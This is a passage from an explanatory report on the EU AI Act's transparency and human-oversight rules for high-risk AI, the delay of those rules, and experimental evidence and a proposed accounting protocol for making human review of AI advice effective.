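The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must cover accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The Act requires oversight to fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't prescribe a single workflow.

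These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it postponed them to August 2, 2028.

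The experiments suggest that an explanation alone can't achieve what these laws aim for. Heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, though that model read X-rays and so would not qualify for the US exemption. Written explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. To review a recommendation independently, a clinician needs the patient's data, the medical evidence and enough time, as well as the software's explanation.

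A regulator might still accept an explanation as compliance, since the experiments tested people's decisions, not what the law requires. A developer would have stronger evidence of effective oversight if it gave people the finished system, planted errors and measured how often they rejected wrong and right advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that policies requiring human involvement assume that the person can correct the AI's failures. In an article from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca warns that oversight may fail unless someone deliberately designs how the person and the AI work together.

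### A proposal for accountants

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol that combines several of these designs. An accountant records her own estimate before she sees the AI's output, which must link its claims to sources. She then checks the evidence and reasoning, and writes down her conclusion and why she accepted or rejected the advice.

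The AI's role depends on the task. When a bank estimates its loan losses, a language model could take the lead in preparing a schedule from assumptions that accountants have already approved, because a reviewer can recalculate the result. An accountant would decide for herself whether unusual conditions justify changing the estimate, because that requires judgment, and the AI would challenge her reasoning.

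Two people tried out the scheme by classifying 20 invented cases. They agreed on the stage of work in all 20 and on the kind of thinking required in 18. But both chose a single kind of thinking, either routine or evaluative, in only 12 cases, so many real tasks may be hard to assign.

Huang and colleagues state that no experiment has tested their division of work with accountants, so its effect on accuracy and workload is unknown. They warn that a mistaken first estimate could anchor later judgments and that compulsory checks could become a formality. They add that a process can be easy to audit and still produce poor judgments.
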